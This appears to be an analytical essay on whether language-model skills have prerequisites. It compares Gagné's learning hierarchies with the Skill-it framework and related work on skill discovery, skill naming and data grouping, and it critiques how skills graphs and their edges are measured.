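# Do language-model skills have prerequisites? Evidence from data ordering and skill labeling

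## Skills, prerequisites and the two kinds of evidence

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. Suppose a developer wants a model to read a Spanish passage and write a sensible question about it in Spanish. The obvious training examples are Spanish passages paired with Spanish questions, but these are rare. In Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks that researchers use for training, Spanish accounts for 5% of the data, question writing for 4%, and question writing in Spanish for only 0.2%. The developer can train on the small set of Spanish questions alone, or she can use part of the training for other Spanish text and English questions, in the hope that the model will then learn to write Spanish questions faster.

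Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* that language models, like human pupils, learn some skills more efficiently once they have learned others. If they are right, one could draw a graph of which skills help a model learn which others, and use it to choose training data. Other researchers give a model a maths problem, ask it to name the skill that the problem needs, and use the name to help the model solve it. Both groups present their work as a way to understand language models as well as to improve them. Whether either kind of evidence reveals any structure inside a model is a harder question, because saying that a model has a "skill" can mean several different things.

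### How a model trains, and what the experiments can vary

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows more probable. This procedure, called next-token prediction, makes no reference to skills. If the model gets better at Spanish or at questions, it does so as a by-product of getting better at predicting text that contains them.

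To measure progress, researchers set some text aside, never train on it, and compute the model's average prediction error there. This is the validation loss. For a held-out text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over the T positions and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 at that position (with natural logarithms). At 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at certainty it is zero, so lower is better. The text has to be held out because a model can memorise its training examples, and a low error on those would show little.

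Validation loss is convenient, but it averages over all tokens, and most of the words in a Spanish question are ordinary Spanish words. A model could lower its loss on Spanish questions by getting better at Spanish grammar without getting better at thinking of good questions. So a lower loss on a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has improved at the skill the dataset is labeled with.

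Training takes money and computing time, so researchers fix a budget of tokens or training steps. Each step adjusts the parameters once on a small batch of text. Under a fixed budget, every step used on English questions leaves one fewer for Spanish questions, so the English questions are worth including only if they help more than the Spanish ones they replace.

Pre-training starts from a model with random parameters and uses a very large and varied body of text. Continual pre-training and fine-tuning both train an existing model further, and their parameter updates can be exactly the same. Chen and colleagues distinguish them by their goals. In continual pre-training, they want the model to learn every skill in the training data, while in fine-tuning they want it to learn only one skill or a few. They also consider a setting in which the skills they want to improve do not appear in the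 training data.

A pre-trained model's training data probably included a good deal of Spanish and plenty of questions. If the model has already learned a skill, more training on it may not help with the next skill, even if the next skill depends heavily on it. Experiments that start with a pre-trained model can therefore detect only the benefit of additional training, beyond what the model has already learned.

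The developer controls the data mixture, the proportions in which training draws on different groups of data. Balanced sampling draws equally from every group, for example by taking a quarter of each batch from each of Spanish questions, English questions, Spanish answers and English answers. A curriculum changes the proportions as training goes on, typically from easy material to hard. The word "prerequisite" suggests that one thing comes before another, but a fixed mixture has no such order. If a fixed mixture of English and Spanish questions beats Spanish questions alone, the English questions helped, but we can't tell from this whether they would have helped more by coming first.

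The researchers who work with skill names mostly change the prompt, the text that the model receives when someone uses it, and leave the parameters alone. A prompt can include exemplars, which are solved problems placed before the new problem. Exemplars affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt. A better answer after a good exemplar is therefore evidence about how the model uses its prompt, but it doesn't show how the model learned anything.

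### Gagné's learning hierarchies

The idea that skills have prerequisites is much older than language models. Chen and colleagues say they took inspiration from education research, where the classic version of the idea is the psychologist Robert Gagné's learning hierarchy.

In the early 1960s Gagné was studying how people learn from programmed instruction, teaching material that leads a learner through a topic in small steps. One task was to find formulas for the sums of number series, and some learners did far better than others with the same material. Gagné suspected that the weaker learners lacked particular skills that the material required but did not teach, though he recalls in *Learning Hierarchies* (Gagné, 1968) that he could have put the difference down to intelligence "and let it go at that". To find these skills, he asked what a person would already have to be able to do to learn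 the final task from spoken or written directions alone. Then he asked the same question about each answer. This gave him nine subordinate skills. Some were surprising, such as finding a number in a table from the letters of its row and column. That skill has no logical connection with number series, but a learner needs it to spot a pattern in a table of numbers.

Solving linear equations was another early case. Phillips, in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*, describes how Gagné and his colleague Paradise built a hierarchy for that task in 1961 and studied transfer within it, meaning how far having one skill changes the learning of another. For example, a pupil who cannot subtract 4 from both sides of 3x + 4 = 19, or cannot divide 15 by 3, will get little from even repeated lessons on solving for x.

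How would one know that a hierarchy is right? The most direct test is to teach. Find out which of the subordinate skills a learner lacks, teach those, then give directions for the final task without any practice on it, and see whether the learner can now do it. A cheaper method looks only at who passes which tests. Gagné's theory rules out one pattern, in which a learner passes the higher task and fails the lower one. Phillips gives the ratio that Gagné used to score a pair of tasks:

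(both passed + both failed) / (both passed + both failed + higher passed but lower failed).

A perfect hierarchy scores 1, and Gagné accepted 0.90 or above. But this threshold is far too easy to meet. Suppose 100 pupils take tests of addition and map reading, and 95 pass both, 3 pass only addition and 2 pass only map reading. The ratio is 95/98, or 0.97, if addition is treated as the higher skill, and 95/97, or 0.98, if map reading is. Each skill therefore counts as a prerequisite of the other, merely because most of the pupils had learned both at school. For this reason, Phillips treats earlier schooling as a confounder whenever the evidence consists only of test scores.

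The rigorous alternative, which Phillips credits to Richard White, is to teach the skills in every possible order to different groups and see which order works best. This takes k! groups for k skills, which is 120 groups for five skills and more than three million for ten. It is impractical with pupils for all but the smallest hierarchies. It is somewhat more practical with language models, because a researcher can start every training run from the same saved copy of a model, whereas a pupil can't be returned to an earlier state. But the number of orders still grows just as fast, and each run costs money.

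Gagné also held two different views of how much a prerequisite matters. In 1963, as Phillips reports, he proposed that a person who has not mastered a supporting topic will be unable to learn the topic above it. In a recorded lecture for Florida State University, he likewise defines subordinate skills as those without which the new skill would be impossible to learn. In a milder 1968 article, he allows that an individual may skip a step or use a skill from a quite different field instead, and he describes a hierarchy as the "most probable expectation of greatest positive transfer" for a whole group of learners.

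A skill is a unit of behaviour tied to a set of data, such that training on part of the set improves the model on the rest. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if learning A reduces the training needed to learn B. A model without A may still learn B, but with more training. This definition is more useful for language models than the strict one, under which B cannot be learned without A. Showing that a prerequisite is strict requires much stronger evidence.

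Gagné's account of why prerequisites help also bears on models. In his lecture, he says that the learner builds the old skills into the new one. A child who learns to add two-digit numbers combines adding single digits with carrying, and both remain in use as parts of the new skill. In his larger hierarchy for subtraction, the top skill is subtracting whole numbers of any size. Below it are several awkward cases of borrowing, such as borrowing in adjacent columns or across a zero. These all depend on borrowing once, which depends on recognising when to borrow, and at the bottom is simple subtraction. The awkward cases have no fixed order among themselves, so the hierarchy branches and cannot be reduced to a list of lessons. Gagné accepts that an able pupil may learn a skill and its prerequisites in the same stretch of time, and he does not count this against the hierarchy.

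Gagné's 1968 article compares the skills in a hierarchy to "subroutines of a program" and denies that they are facts a learner could state. He came to this view after he and one of his students drew up a hierarchy for forecasting the weather from a chart. It listed what a child would need to know, and the lessons based on it did not work. Gagné thought they failed because the hierarchy listed knowledge instead of things the child could do. If he is right, a learner may be able to describe a skill without having it, and vice versa.

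Later work in education treats skills as hidden causes of test results. In *Discovering Prerequisite Relationships among Knowledge Components* (2014), Scheines, Silver and Goldin ask whether pupils should learn the area of a square before that of a rectangle. The square is simpler, but it is also a special case of the rectangle, so one can argue for either order. They doubt that experts can answer such questions reliably, and propose inferring the order from test data with causal discovery methods. Suppose A is a prerequisite of B, B is a prerequisite of C, and A affects C only through B. Then once we know that a student has mastered B, learning that she has also mastered A should not change our estimate of whether she has mastered C. Patterns like this narrow down the possible prerequisite graphs, although Scheines, Silver and Goldin note that such data leave the direction of some arrows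 undetermined.

### Three claims that sound alike

Gagné's single theory held both that learning one skill speeds up learning another and that the second skill contains the first. For language models, it is better to treat these claims separately and to add a third, about skill names, that Gagné would have distrusted.

1. The training claim: training on A makes B cheaper to learn.
2. The naming claim: a model can name the skills a problem needs, and the names are useful.
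3. The mechanism claim: inside the model, the computation for B uses the computation for A.

The training claim is about the effects of data, so researchers can test it by training copies of a model on different data and comparing the results on B. They must also decide whether to count earlier training. Suppose a model needs 1,000 steps on Spanish questions to reach a certain loss, but only 700 after 600 steps on English questions. If the model has already had the English training, the developer saves 300 steps. If she still has to do that training, the total is 1,300 steps, 300 more than with Spanish alone. Gagné's theory leaves out earlier training, since the pupil arrives with whatever she has already learned. Chen and colleagues count the training on both skills toward a single total, which is a more demanding standard and fits the developer's problem better.

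The naming claim is about behaviour. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) have a model choose a skill name for a maths problem, then show it solved problems with the same name as exemplars. One can test whether the names are sensible and whether the exemplars help without looking inside the model. But Didolkar and colleagues also offer the names as evidence of metacognitive knowledge, meaning knowledge of one's own thinking, and want them to be relevant to the model's own reasoning. That is a step towards the mechanism claim, which the usefulness of the names does not establish. A model could produce the label "percentage calculation" because the problem contains the word "percent". The exemplars under that label would then be other percentage problems, which might well help regardless of how the model works out the answer.

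The mechanism claim is about the components and representations inside a model that cause its answers, which a learning curve doesn't show. In the two-digit addition case, it would mean that when the model adds 47 and 38, it runs the same internal process that it runs for 7 plus 8. One way to test this is to find the components that do single-digit sums, disable them, and see whether two-digit sums fail more than they do after comparable damage elsewhere in the model.

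The training claim can be true where the mechanism claim is false. English questions might speed up the learning of Spanish ones because they teach the model the format of the task, or because a larger and more varied set of examples keeps it from memorising the few Spanish ones. Neither explanation requires the model to use its machinery for English questions when it writes Spanish ones. The reverse is also possible. A pre-trained model may already be so good at single-digit sums that more practice on them doesn't improve its longer sums, even though it uses single-digit sums in every longer one.

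How much this matters depends on the goal. A developer who wants to train a model for less money needs only the training claim, and if English questions save her money, she doesn't need to know why. Someone who wants better answers from a finished model needs only the naming claim. But a developer who hopes to remove a dangerous ability by removing a simpler one it supposedly depends on is relying on the mechanism claim. If the two skills merely happened to train well together, the dangerous one may survive.

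## What counts as a skill in training data

Researchers must decide which texts belong to which skill before they can test whether training on one skill makes another easier to learn. Chen and colleagues require only that training a model on some of a skill's texts lowers its validation loss, on average, on the rest.

### How little the definition rules out

Skills in this sense vary widely in scope. Two examples from Chen and colleagues are writing Spanish questions about a subset of Wikipedia articles and predicting the next token in an archive of tax court rulings. Although nobody would ordinarily call a random half of a large corpus a skill, it also fits the definition, because a model that trains on some of it will get better at predicting the rest.

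It is hard to find a set of texts that does not count as the data of a skill. Even a list of random phone numbers counts until the model's loss on held-out numbers falls to about 2.3 per digit, which is the loss from giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The model cannot learn to predict a number it has never seen, but training will lower its loss towards that floor because it can learn that phone numbers consist of digits.

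The definition also depends on the model. Single-digit addition is not a skill for a model that already does it perfectly, because the model has no room to improve, although we would normally say that it has the skill. The definition alone also doesn't determine where one skill ends and another begins, or how many skills a dataset contains, because half of a skill's data will usually qualify as a skill, and so will two skills combined.

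Chen and colleagues also require a set's skills graph to be neither complete nor empty, and they call a set of skills that meets this condition an ordered skill set. They exclude uninteresting groups mainly through this second condition.

### How the choice of groups decides the graph

An edge from A to B in a skills graph means, roughly, that training on A helps the model with B. In a complete graph, every data group helps every other. A random partition of a corpus should give a complete graph, because each part is a sample of the same text. A developer then does no better by choosing among the groups than by sampling at random. In an empty graph, no group helps any other, so a developer who wants one skill should train only on that skill's data. The graph is useful for choosing data only between these extremes, where a developer can include the groups that have edges to the skill she wants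 and leave out those that don't.

Chen and colleagues estimated graphs for three datasets, each divided into groups that look sensible. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions with answers, all written by an OpenAI model. They grouped the instructions by verb, such as "list", "edit" or "calculate", and put those that began with a question in a separate group. The resulting graph, with 38 groups, was 97.4% dense. It may even have been complete. The researchers set the edges from each group to itself to zero, and if those still count as possible edges, a graph with every other edge has a density of 37/38, or 97.4%. As one would expect from such a graph, balanced sampling over the 38 groups improved the average validation loss by only 0.007 over random sampling. A shared verb is probably a poor sign of a shared skill. "Describe a sunset" and "describe how a battery works" share little besides the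 verb, whereas every example in Alpaca trains the model to follow an instruction.

By contrast, grouping the Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative texts, by its 31 sources gave a graph that was 3.9% dense. Chen and colleagues suggest that empty graphs can arise when skills are too narrow, as with Spanish maths problems and English poems. That explanation doesn't fit the Pile of Law very well, because its groups are whole archives of documents. Grouping Natural Instructions by task category gave a density of 42.7%, and Chen and colleagues report most of their gains with real text on this dataset.

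These three densities are not fully comparable because the training settings differed. For Alpaca, the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) a tenth as large as for the other two. They measured the effects of 150 training steps on Alpaca and the Pile of Law, but only 100 on Natural Instructions. Large updates on one legal archive might overwrite what the model had learned about the others and raise the loss on them, while smaller updates might have produced a modest general improvement. The settings could therefore explain some of the gap between 97.4% and 3.9%.

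Density also ignores how strong the edges are. If every group helped every other but one helped ten times as much as the rest, the graph would be complete, yet a developer would still have an excellent reason to favor that group. For Alpaca, the tiny gain from balanced sampling is more direct evidence than the density that this grouping is of little use. Intermediate densities can also mislead. If training on one group had no real effect on another, random fluctuation would still lower the measured loss on the second group about half the time, so a graph of such measurements would be roughly 50% dense. A density of 42.7% is therefore not enough to show that Natural Instructions has an order. Showing that requires training on the individual edges and confirming their effects.

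### Recovering known skills without labels

If obvious categories such as verbs and sources work badly, perhaps the groups can be found automatically. Chen and colleagues tried this on LEGO, a synthetic reasoning task in which they knew the right answer. Each sample assigns the value 0 or 1 to five letters and then asks for one of them. For example:

`h = val d, k = not w, s = not h, w = val 1, d = not k. d = ?`

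Here "val" copies a value and "not" flips it. Only w is given a value directly, which is 1, so k is 0 and d, the letter the question asks about, is 1. The full chain is w, k, d, h, s. Because d comes third, this sample belongs to skill 3, and a question about s would belong to skill 5. The clauses appear in scrambled order and the letters vary, so samples of different skills look almost the same.

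The researchers took 500 held-out samples, 100 for each skill, and sorted them into five groups using k-means clustering, which places each point in the group whose average is nearest. The points were embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. Clustering embeddings from a pre-trained model put about 25% of the samples in the right group, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Embeddings from a separate model built for comparing sentences did slightly worse than those from the pre-trained model, while embeddings from a model trained on LEGO reached 38.4%.

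They did much better with loss histories. They trained the model ten times on different random mixtures of the five skills and recorded the loss on every held-out sample at 120 points in each run. Clustering the samples on their 1,200 losses each gave an accuracy of 61.0%. The idea is that samples of the same skill become easier for the model at the same time, even if nothing in their wording connects them. Using ten mixtures helps because two skills that improve together in one run may improve at different times in another.

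The comparison may be unfair to embeddings, though. They came from a model trained with random sampling for 6,000 steps. In another LEGO experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with random sampling for the same number of steps, on unbalanced data, mastered only skill 1. On the other four skills it got between 48% and 58% of answers right, where guessing would get 50%. If the embeddings came from a similar model, they probably could not separate the skills that the model had not learned. A method that identifies skill 1 perfectly and guesses among the rest would score 40%, close to the 38.4% observed. Even the better method puts 39% of samples in the wrong group, although it uses ten training runs and is given the correct number of groups. In slides for a talk on the work, Chen and colleagues list discovering skills from data as future work.

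### Gradients and hidden breakthroughs

Loss histories show which examples improved together. Gradients offer a way to predict it. The gradient for an example is the list of changes to the parameters that would raise the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Suppose the model takes a small training step of size η on example x. To a first approximation, the loss on another example y changes by

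−η (g_x · g_y),

where g_x and g_y are the two gradients and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on x lowers the loss on y. Groups of examples with similar gradients should therefore satisfy the definition of a skill particularly well, at least for the next training step.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use gradients to find skills. They conjectured that what a model learns divides into discrete units, called quanta, that are each either learned or not, and that a model learns the most frequently useful ones first. The overall loss still falls smoothly as models grow because it averages over many sudden improvements. To illustrate this, they built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, and networks learned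 the subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. They then used gradients to cluster a language model's next-token predictions, and many of the clusters corresponded to a recognisable behaviour.

A quantum is a much more ambitious notion than a skill in the sense of Chen and colleagues, because Michaud and colleagues define it as an indivisible computational module within the model. Similar gradients show that two predictions call for similar changes to the parameters. This could happen for several reasons, so it doesn't establish that a cluster corresponds to a module. Michaud and colleagues also followed the loss on individual tokens across models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss fell at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, most tokens draw on several quanta, and a method that gives every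 token a single cluster cannot represent this.

A single token can require more than one skill. To write the tens digit of 47 + 38, a model has to add 4, 3 and the 1 carried from the ones column, so the token could be grouped with other tens digits or with other carries. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found a way to put it in both groups. They trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the output tokens by their loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. Even in the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51.4% of tokens involved one. This is close to what random clusters would give, because carries occur in nearly half of all such positions.

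Their alternative divides up the loss itself. Between two saved copies of the model, the parameters move by some amount Δθ. For a chosen direction b in parameter space, the part of token x's loss change that belongs to that direction is approximately

(b · g_x)(b · Δθ),

and the parts for all the directions add up to roughly the whole change. (The full method adds a correction for the curvature of the loss, and takes its directions from those in which the loss curves most sharply.) Kangaslahti and colleagues then cluster the tokens separately for each direction, so a token can belong to a digit group in one and a carrying group in another. The best carrying cluster now contained 97.3% carries.

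The method clusters along as many as 50 directions, so picking the best cluster can make it look better than it is. But luck is unlikely to explain the result, because the second direction alone yielded a cluster with 90% carries. It is less clear whether the method works beyond arithmetic. On a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, it found clusters for grammatical patterns, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels by hand and had no list of correct skills to check them against. They also haven't tried the method on large models, where computing the directions and saving so many copies would take a lot of processing power and storage.

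### Regrouping data by meaning

A developer may not care whether her groups match any recognised skill, as long as they improve training. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) judge groups by this standard in *R&B*. They argue that the examples in a good group have similar gradients, and that the group's average gradient differs clearly from those of other groups. Computing gradients for every possible grouping would take too much computation, so they cluster the texts by their embeddings and assume that texts with similar meanings have similar gradients.

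The clusters cut across the categories that people had assigned. Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions with answers, came sorted into eight task types, such as summarisation, classification and brainstorming. Clustering regrouped the instructions into seven groups, several based on topics such as music, sport, or films and celebrities. With balanced sampling over the new groups, the loss of a model with 125 million parameters fell from 2.788 to 2.761. On part of Natural Instructions, replacing 38 task categories with 30 clusters lowered the loss from 2.591 to 2.454.

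Some of these gains may be an artefact of scoring. Ge and colleagues train models to minimise the loss averaged over groups. If they also calculated the reported losses this way, changing the groups changed how the models were scored as well as how they were trained. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on 90 easy test examples and 4 on 10 hard ones. Its average over two groups is 3 if the hard examples form their own group, but 2.2 if both groups contain the same mixture of easy and hard examples. A convincing comparison would use one fixed test to score models trained on either grouping.

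Differences between the two datasets can explain why embeddings succeed on Natural Instructions but fail on LEGO. Natural Instructions contains texts on many subjects, which embeddings are good at telling apart. LEGO samples all have the same subject, or none, and differ only in how many reasoning steps they need. Clustering by meaning may well give useful groups for a varied collection of texts and still miss skills that build on other skills.

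### Is a skills graph arbitrary?

A skills graph depends on how the data is divided as well as on the model. If the same texts are grouped differently, the nodes and edges change. A sceptic could therefore call the graph arbitrary. The problem is worse because Chen and colleagues count a set of groups as an ordered skill set only if its graph is neither complete nor empty. A researcher who tries grouping by verb, then by source, then by task category, and stops when the graph looks interesting, has partly selected the order she reports.

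Chen and colleagues reply in their slides that skills are a "model-centric concept". Tasks and sources are candidate skills, to be judged by how the model learns. This seems right but incomplete. If training on English questions lowers the loss on Spanish ones, that is a fact about the model and the two sets of texts, regardless of who separated them. Some groupings also predict learning better than others. Random groups give a developer no basis for choosing one over another, while grouping examples by loss history recovered most of the LEGO skills. On three of the four datasets that Ge and colleagues tested, clearer separation between clusters correlated moderately to strongly with lower loss after training.

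But many partitions could predict better than a random one. The best number of groups ranged from 7 to 100 across the datasets that Ge and colleagues tried. The best partition can also depend on the training method. They ran Skill-It, Chen and colleagues' method for choosing data with a skills graph, on both versions of Natural Instructions. Its loss was 0.041 higher than that of balanced sampling with the original categories and 0.358 higher with the new clusters, even though the new clusters had seemed much better.

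## What counts as a prerequisite, and how skills graphs are estimated

After dividing the data into groups, a researcher has to decide when one group counts as a prerequisite of another. Under a fixed training budget, the first group has to help the model learn the second more than the data it replaces would.

### The definition of an edge

Chen and colleagues build this comparison into their definition. To find out whether there is an edge from skill A to skill B, choose a validation loss at which the model counts as having learned B. Train one copy of the model on B's data alone until it reaches that loss. Train another copy on an equal mixture of A's data and B's data until it reaches the same loss on B. If N(B) is the amount of data needed with B alone and N(A,B) is the amount needed with the mixture, there is an edge from A to B when

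N(A,B) ≤ N(B).

This is a demanding test because only half of the mixture is about B. Suppose training on B alone takes 1,000 steps. If A's data had no effect on B, the mixture would take 2,000 steps, since the model would still need 1,000 steps on B. There is an edge only if A's data at least halves the amount of B's data that the model needs. If A reduces it only from 1,000 steps to 700, the mixture takes 1,400 steps and there is no edge, even though A helps.

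The equal proportions can also hide a useful skill. For example, the model might need only 50 steps on A to reduce the steps it needs on B from 1,000 to 700. A developer who knew this could finish in 750 steps, but the equal mixture would still take 1,400 because it keeps supplying A's data long after the model has stopped benefiting from it.

If A and B are random halves of the same corpus, N(A,B) and N(B) should be equal, so a random partition gives a complete graph only because the definition counts a tie as an edge. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues describe an edge as a reduction in the training needed, and under that description a random partition would have no edges.

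Since the mixture is fixed, the test doesn't require the model to learn A before B.

### Two ways to estimate a graph

The more direct method is to train on every pair of skills. Chen and colleagues train a copy of the model on each skill alone for a fixed number of steps and record how far the loss on that skill falls. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on each pair of skills mixed together. If training on the mixture of A and B lowers the loss on B further than training on B alone did, they draw an edge from A to B. The edge can also have a weight, typically proportional to the difference.

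A single run on a mixture of A and B can show whether each skill helps the other. With k skills, the pairwise method therefore takes k runs on single skills and k(k − 1)/2 runs on pairs. That is 15 runs for the five LEGO skills, but 1,770 for the 59 task categories that Chen and colleagues use in one experiment on Natural Instructions.

The pairwise method compares losses after a fixed amount of training, whereas the definition compares the amounts of data needed to reach a fixed loss. The two tests agree if one learning curve stays below the other throughout, but they can disagree if the curves cross. Suppose that a model training on B alone reaches a loss of 1.0 after 200 steps and then levels off at 0.8, while the mixture takes 300 steps to reach 1.0 but eventually falls to 0.5. A researcher who stops both runs after 200 steps finds no edge, but one who stops them after 2,000 finds a strong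 one. The result under the definition also depends on whether "learning B" means reaching a loss of 1.0 or 0.5.

The method that needs less compute trains on only one skill at a time. Chen and colleagues train a copy of the model on skill A alone, usually for fewer steps, and measure the loss on every other skill before and after. They draw an edge from A to each skill whose loss falls. This takes k runs, which is 59 instead of 1,770 in the example above. It is also the only option when the developer has no training data for the skills she wants to improve.

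The single-skill method measures transfer, which is not the relation in the definition. Suppose 100 steps on A lower the loss on B from 3.0 to 2.9, while 100 steps on B would lower it to 2.0. The single-skill method draws an edge from A to B. But in a mixture with a fixed budget, A's data would probably be a poor replacement for B's, and the pairwise method would find no edge.

The single-skill method can also miss real prerequisites, including the kind Gagné had in mind. A model could practise single-digit sums for a long time without lowering its loss on two-digit sums, because it never sees a second digit, and still learn two-digit sums much faster afterwards than it would have without the practice. Because the loss did not fall during the practice, the graph would have no edge from single-digit to two-digit sums.

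Chen and colleagues used the single-skill method for every graph they estimated from real text, including Alpaca, the Pile of Law and Natural Instructions. The 42.7% density of the Natural Instructions graph therefore measures transfer, and we can't tell from it how many of those edges would meet the definition. They used the pairwise method only for LEGO and an artificial addition task. In the LEGO graph, a pair of skills gets an edge if it passes either the pairwise or the single-skill test.

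### Four mixtures that worked

The best evidence that some skills meet the definition comes from four mixtures that Chen and colleagues compared directly with training on the target skill alone.

Two of the four use artificial data. In LEGO, skill 3 is working out the third letter in a chain of assignments. A 125-million-parameter model trained on equal parts of skills 1, 2 and 3 reached a loss of 0.01 on skill 3 in 35.9% fewer steps than a model trained on skill 3 alone. In the addition task, the model is given two three-digit numbers to add and must output a single digit of the answer. When trained on equal parts of ones-digit and tens-digit questions, it reached a loss of 0.01 on the ones digit in 32% fewer steps than when trained on ones-digit questions alone.

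The other two come from Natural Instructions and fix training at 600 steps. Training on equal parts Spanish questions, English questions, Spanish answers and English answers lowered the loss on Spanish questions by 4.1% compared with training on Spanish questions alone. For stance detection, which involves identifying the position a text takes on a topic, mixing in text matching data lowered the loss by 11%. Stance detection and text matching both require the model to relate two texts.

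The table compares each mixture with training on the target skill alone. The share of target data follows from the proportions in the mixture.

| Target skill | Mixed in | Total training | Target data | Loss on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO skill 3 | skills 1 and 2 | 64.1% | 21.4% | same |
| Ones digit | tens digit | 68% | 34% | same |
| Spanish questions | English questions, Spanish and English answers | 100% | 25% | 4.1% lower |
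| Stance detection | text matching | 100% | 50% | 11% lower |

The savings are real, and those on artificial data are large. The gain on Spanish questions is more modest than the percentage may suggest. The losses were around 2.5, so a 4.1% reduction is about 0.1, which means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average (for example, 0.11 instead of 0.10). The model achieved this with only a quarter of the Spanish questions, which is impressive.

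It seems unlikely that the result arose because the model trained on Spanish questions alone ran out of new examples and began to memorise old ones. With four examples per batch, 600 steps use 2,400 examples. The collection has more than 4,000 Spanish questions, about 0.2% of its well over two million examples.

Two of the four mixtures contain more than two skills, so they cannot show which edges exist. Chen and colleagues take the Spanish result to suggest that all three added skills have edges to Spanish questions. But English questions could account for the whole benefit while English answers do slight harm. Testing this would require training on each pair. A control with added data unrelated to the target would also help show whether the benefit comes from these particular skills or from variety in general.

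The four mixtures are also examples that Chen and colleagues picked to show that ordered skill sets exist. They do show this, but we can't use them to estimate how common such sets are among the thousands of pairs one could draw from Natural Instructions.

### Which data should count?

All four mixtures beat training on the target alone under any reasonable way of counting data. Other cases depend on how "amount of data" is defined, and Chen and colleagues define it inconsistently. In the caption to their LEGO graph, there is an edge from A to B if the mixture reaches the target loss in fewer steps. In their appendix, there is an edge if the mixture reaches it with less of *B's* data, which is only half of what the model sees.

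The difference decides one of their own examples. In a variant of LEGO, the assignments form a tree instead of a chain:

`c = val 1, y = not w, v = val c, w = not c. y = ?`

The letter c gets its value directly (skill 1). Both w (skill 2) and v (skill 3) depend on c, and y (skill 4) depends on w. A model trained on skill 4 alone reached a loss of 0.01 after 2,100 steps. A model trained on equal parts of skills 2 and 4 took 2,700 steps, including about 1,350 steps' worth of skill-4 data.

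Whether there is an edge from skill 2 to skill 4 depends on what we count. Training on the mixture took 2,700 steps, 29% more than the 2,100 for skill 4 alone, so there is no edge if we count total steps. But the mixture used only 1,350 steps' worth of skill-4 data, so there is an edge if we count only that data. Chen and colleagues describe the mixture's benefit as minor, but there is a benefit only by the second count.

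Both counts are correct, because they answer different questions. If the skill-2 data were useless, the run would have taken about 4,200 steps, so skill 2 clearly helps the model learn skill 4. Adding it saves 750 steps' worth of skill-4 data but uses 1,350 steps' worth of skill-2 data, or 1.8 examples of skill 2 for every example of skill 4 saved. That is a bad trade for a developer who pays for computing time and has all the skill-4 data she wants. It could be an excellent one if skill-4 examples are rare or if experts have to write them by hand. Spanish questions are one such case.

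Still, the definition most naturally refers to total data, and this reading also avoids a problem. If we counted only the target skill's data, adding useless data from another skill would produce a tie, which the definition as written counts as an edge. Any skill would then be a prerequisite of every skill it didn't harm.

The tree result is also a little puzzling, because skill 4 in the tree is two steps from the letter with the known value, just like skill 3 in the chain, where mixing in easier skills saved 35.9% of the steps. But the tree has four letters instead of five, and its mixture left out skill 1. Either difference might explain why the saving disappeared, and Chen and colleagues don't report a run that tests them separately.

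### What an edge can mean

An edge from A to B says that A's data is good value for learning B. At least four relations between the skills could produce it:

- **Strict necessity:** the model cannot learn B without A, however long it trains on B.
- **Cheaper learning:** the model can learn B alone, but needs less training if it also learns A.
- **Mutual help:** A makes B cheaper to learn, and B makes A cheaper to learn.
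- **Similarity:** A's data is so much like B's that training on A is largely training on B.

These can overlap, and similar skills will usually help each other. But a prerequisite, in the full ordinary sense of the word, is strictly necessary, and none of the four mixtures is evidence of strict necessity. The model trained only on LEGO skill 3 also reached a loss of 0.01, though it took longer.

The model learned skill 3 without a single training example that asked for the first or second letter, so separate training data for skills 1 and 2 is not strictly necessary for skill 3. The model may still have learned skills 1 and 2 in the process, since the value of the third letter depends on the first two.

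The addition result is harder to reconcile with the idea that skills build on one another. The tens digit depends on a possible carry from the ones digits, while the ones digit does not depend on the tens column, so if either skill is a prerequisite in the ordinary sense, it is the ones digit. Yet training on tens-digit questions helped the model learn the ones digit, so the measured edge runs from the skill that looks harder to the one that looks easier. Chen and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work showing that models do not always learn the ones digit first. In their own experiments, the ones digit was the hardest of the three for the model to learn.

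Tens-digit questions plausibly help because they resemble ones-digit questions. Both have the same format, and when there is no carry, both require the model to add two digits and give the last digit of the result. Many tens-digit questions are therefore also practice for the ones digit. This would explain why tens-digit questions help at all, but not why they help more than an equal number of extra ones-digit questions would.

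Siblings in the LEGO tree are a clearer case of similarity. The letters w and v are both one step from c, and they differ only in that y depends on w. The reasoning has no arrow between them, because neither is needed to find the other, but training on either skill lowered the loss on the other. In the published curves of Chen and colleagues, each run trains on only one of the two skills, so this is evidence of transfer and not of an edge in the defined sense. The transfer is unsurprising, because skills 2 and 3 are nearly the same. A researcher who grouped the data differently might have made them one node, and the graph would then not have shown that they help each other.

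Chen and colleagues also found that, in the five-letter chain, mixing in skill 2 lowered the loss on skill 4, while mixing in skill 3 left it roughly the same as training on skill 4 alone. One would expect skill 3 to be the best preparation for skill 4, because the fourth letter depends directly on the third. They conclude that intuition about how skills influence each other does not always match how a model learns.

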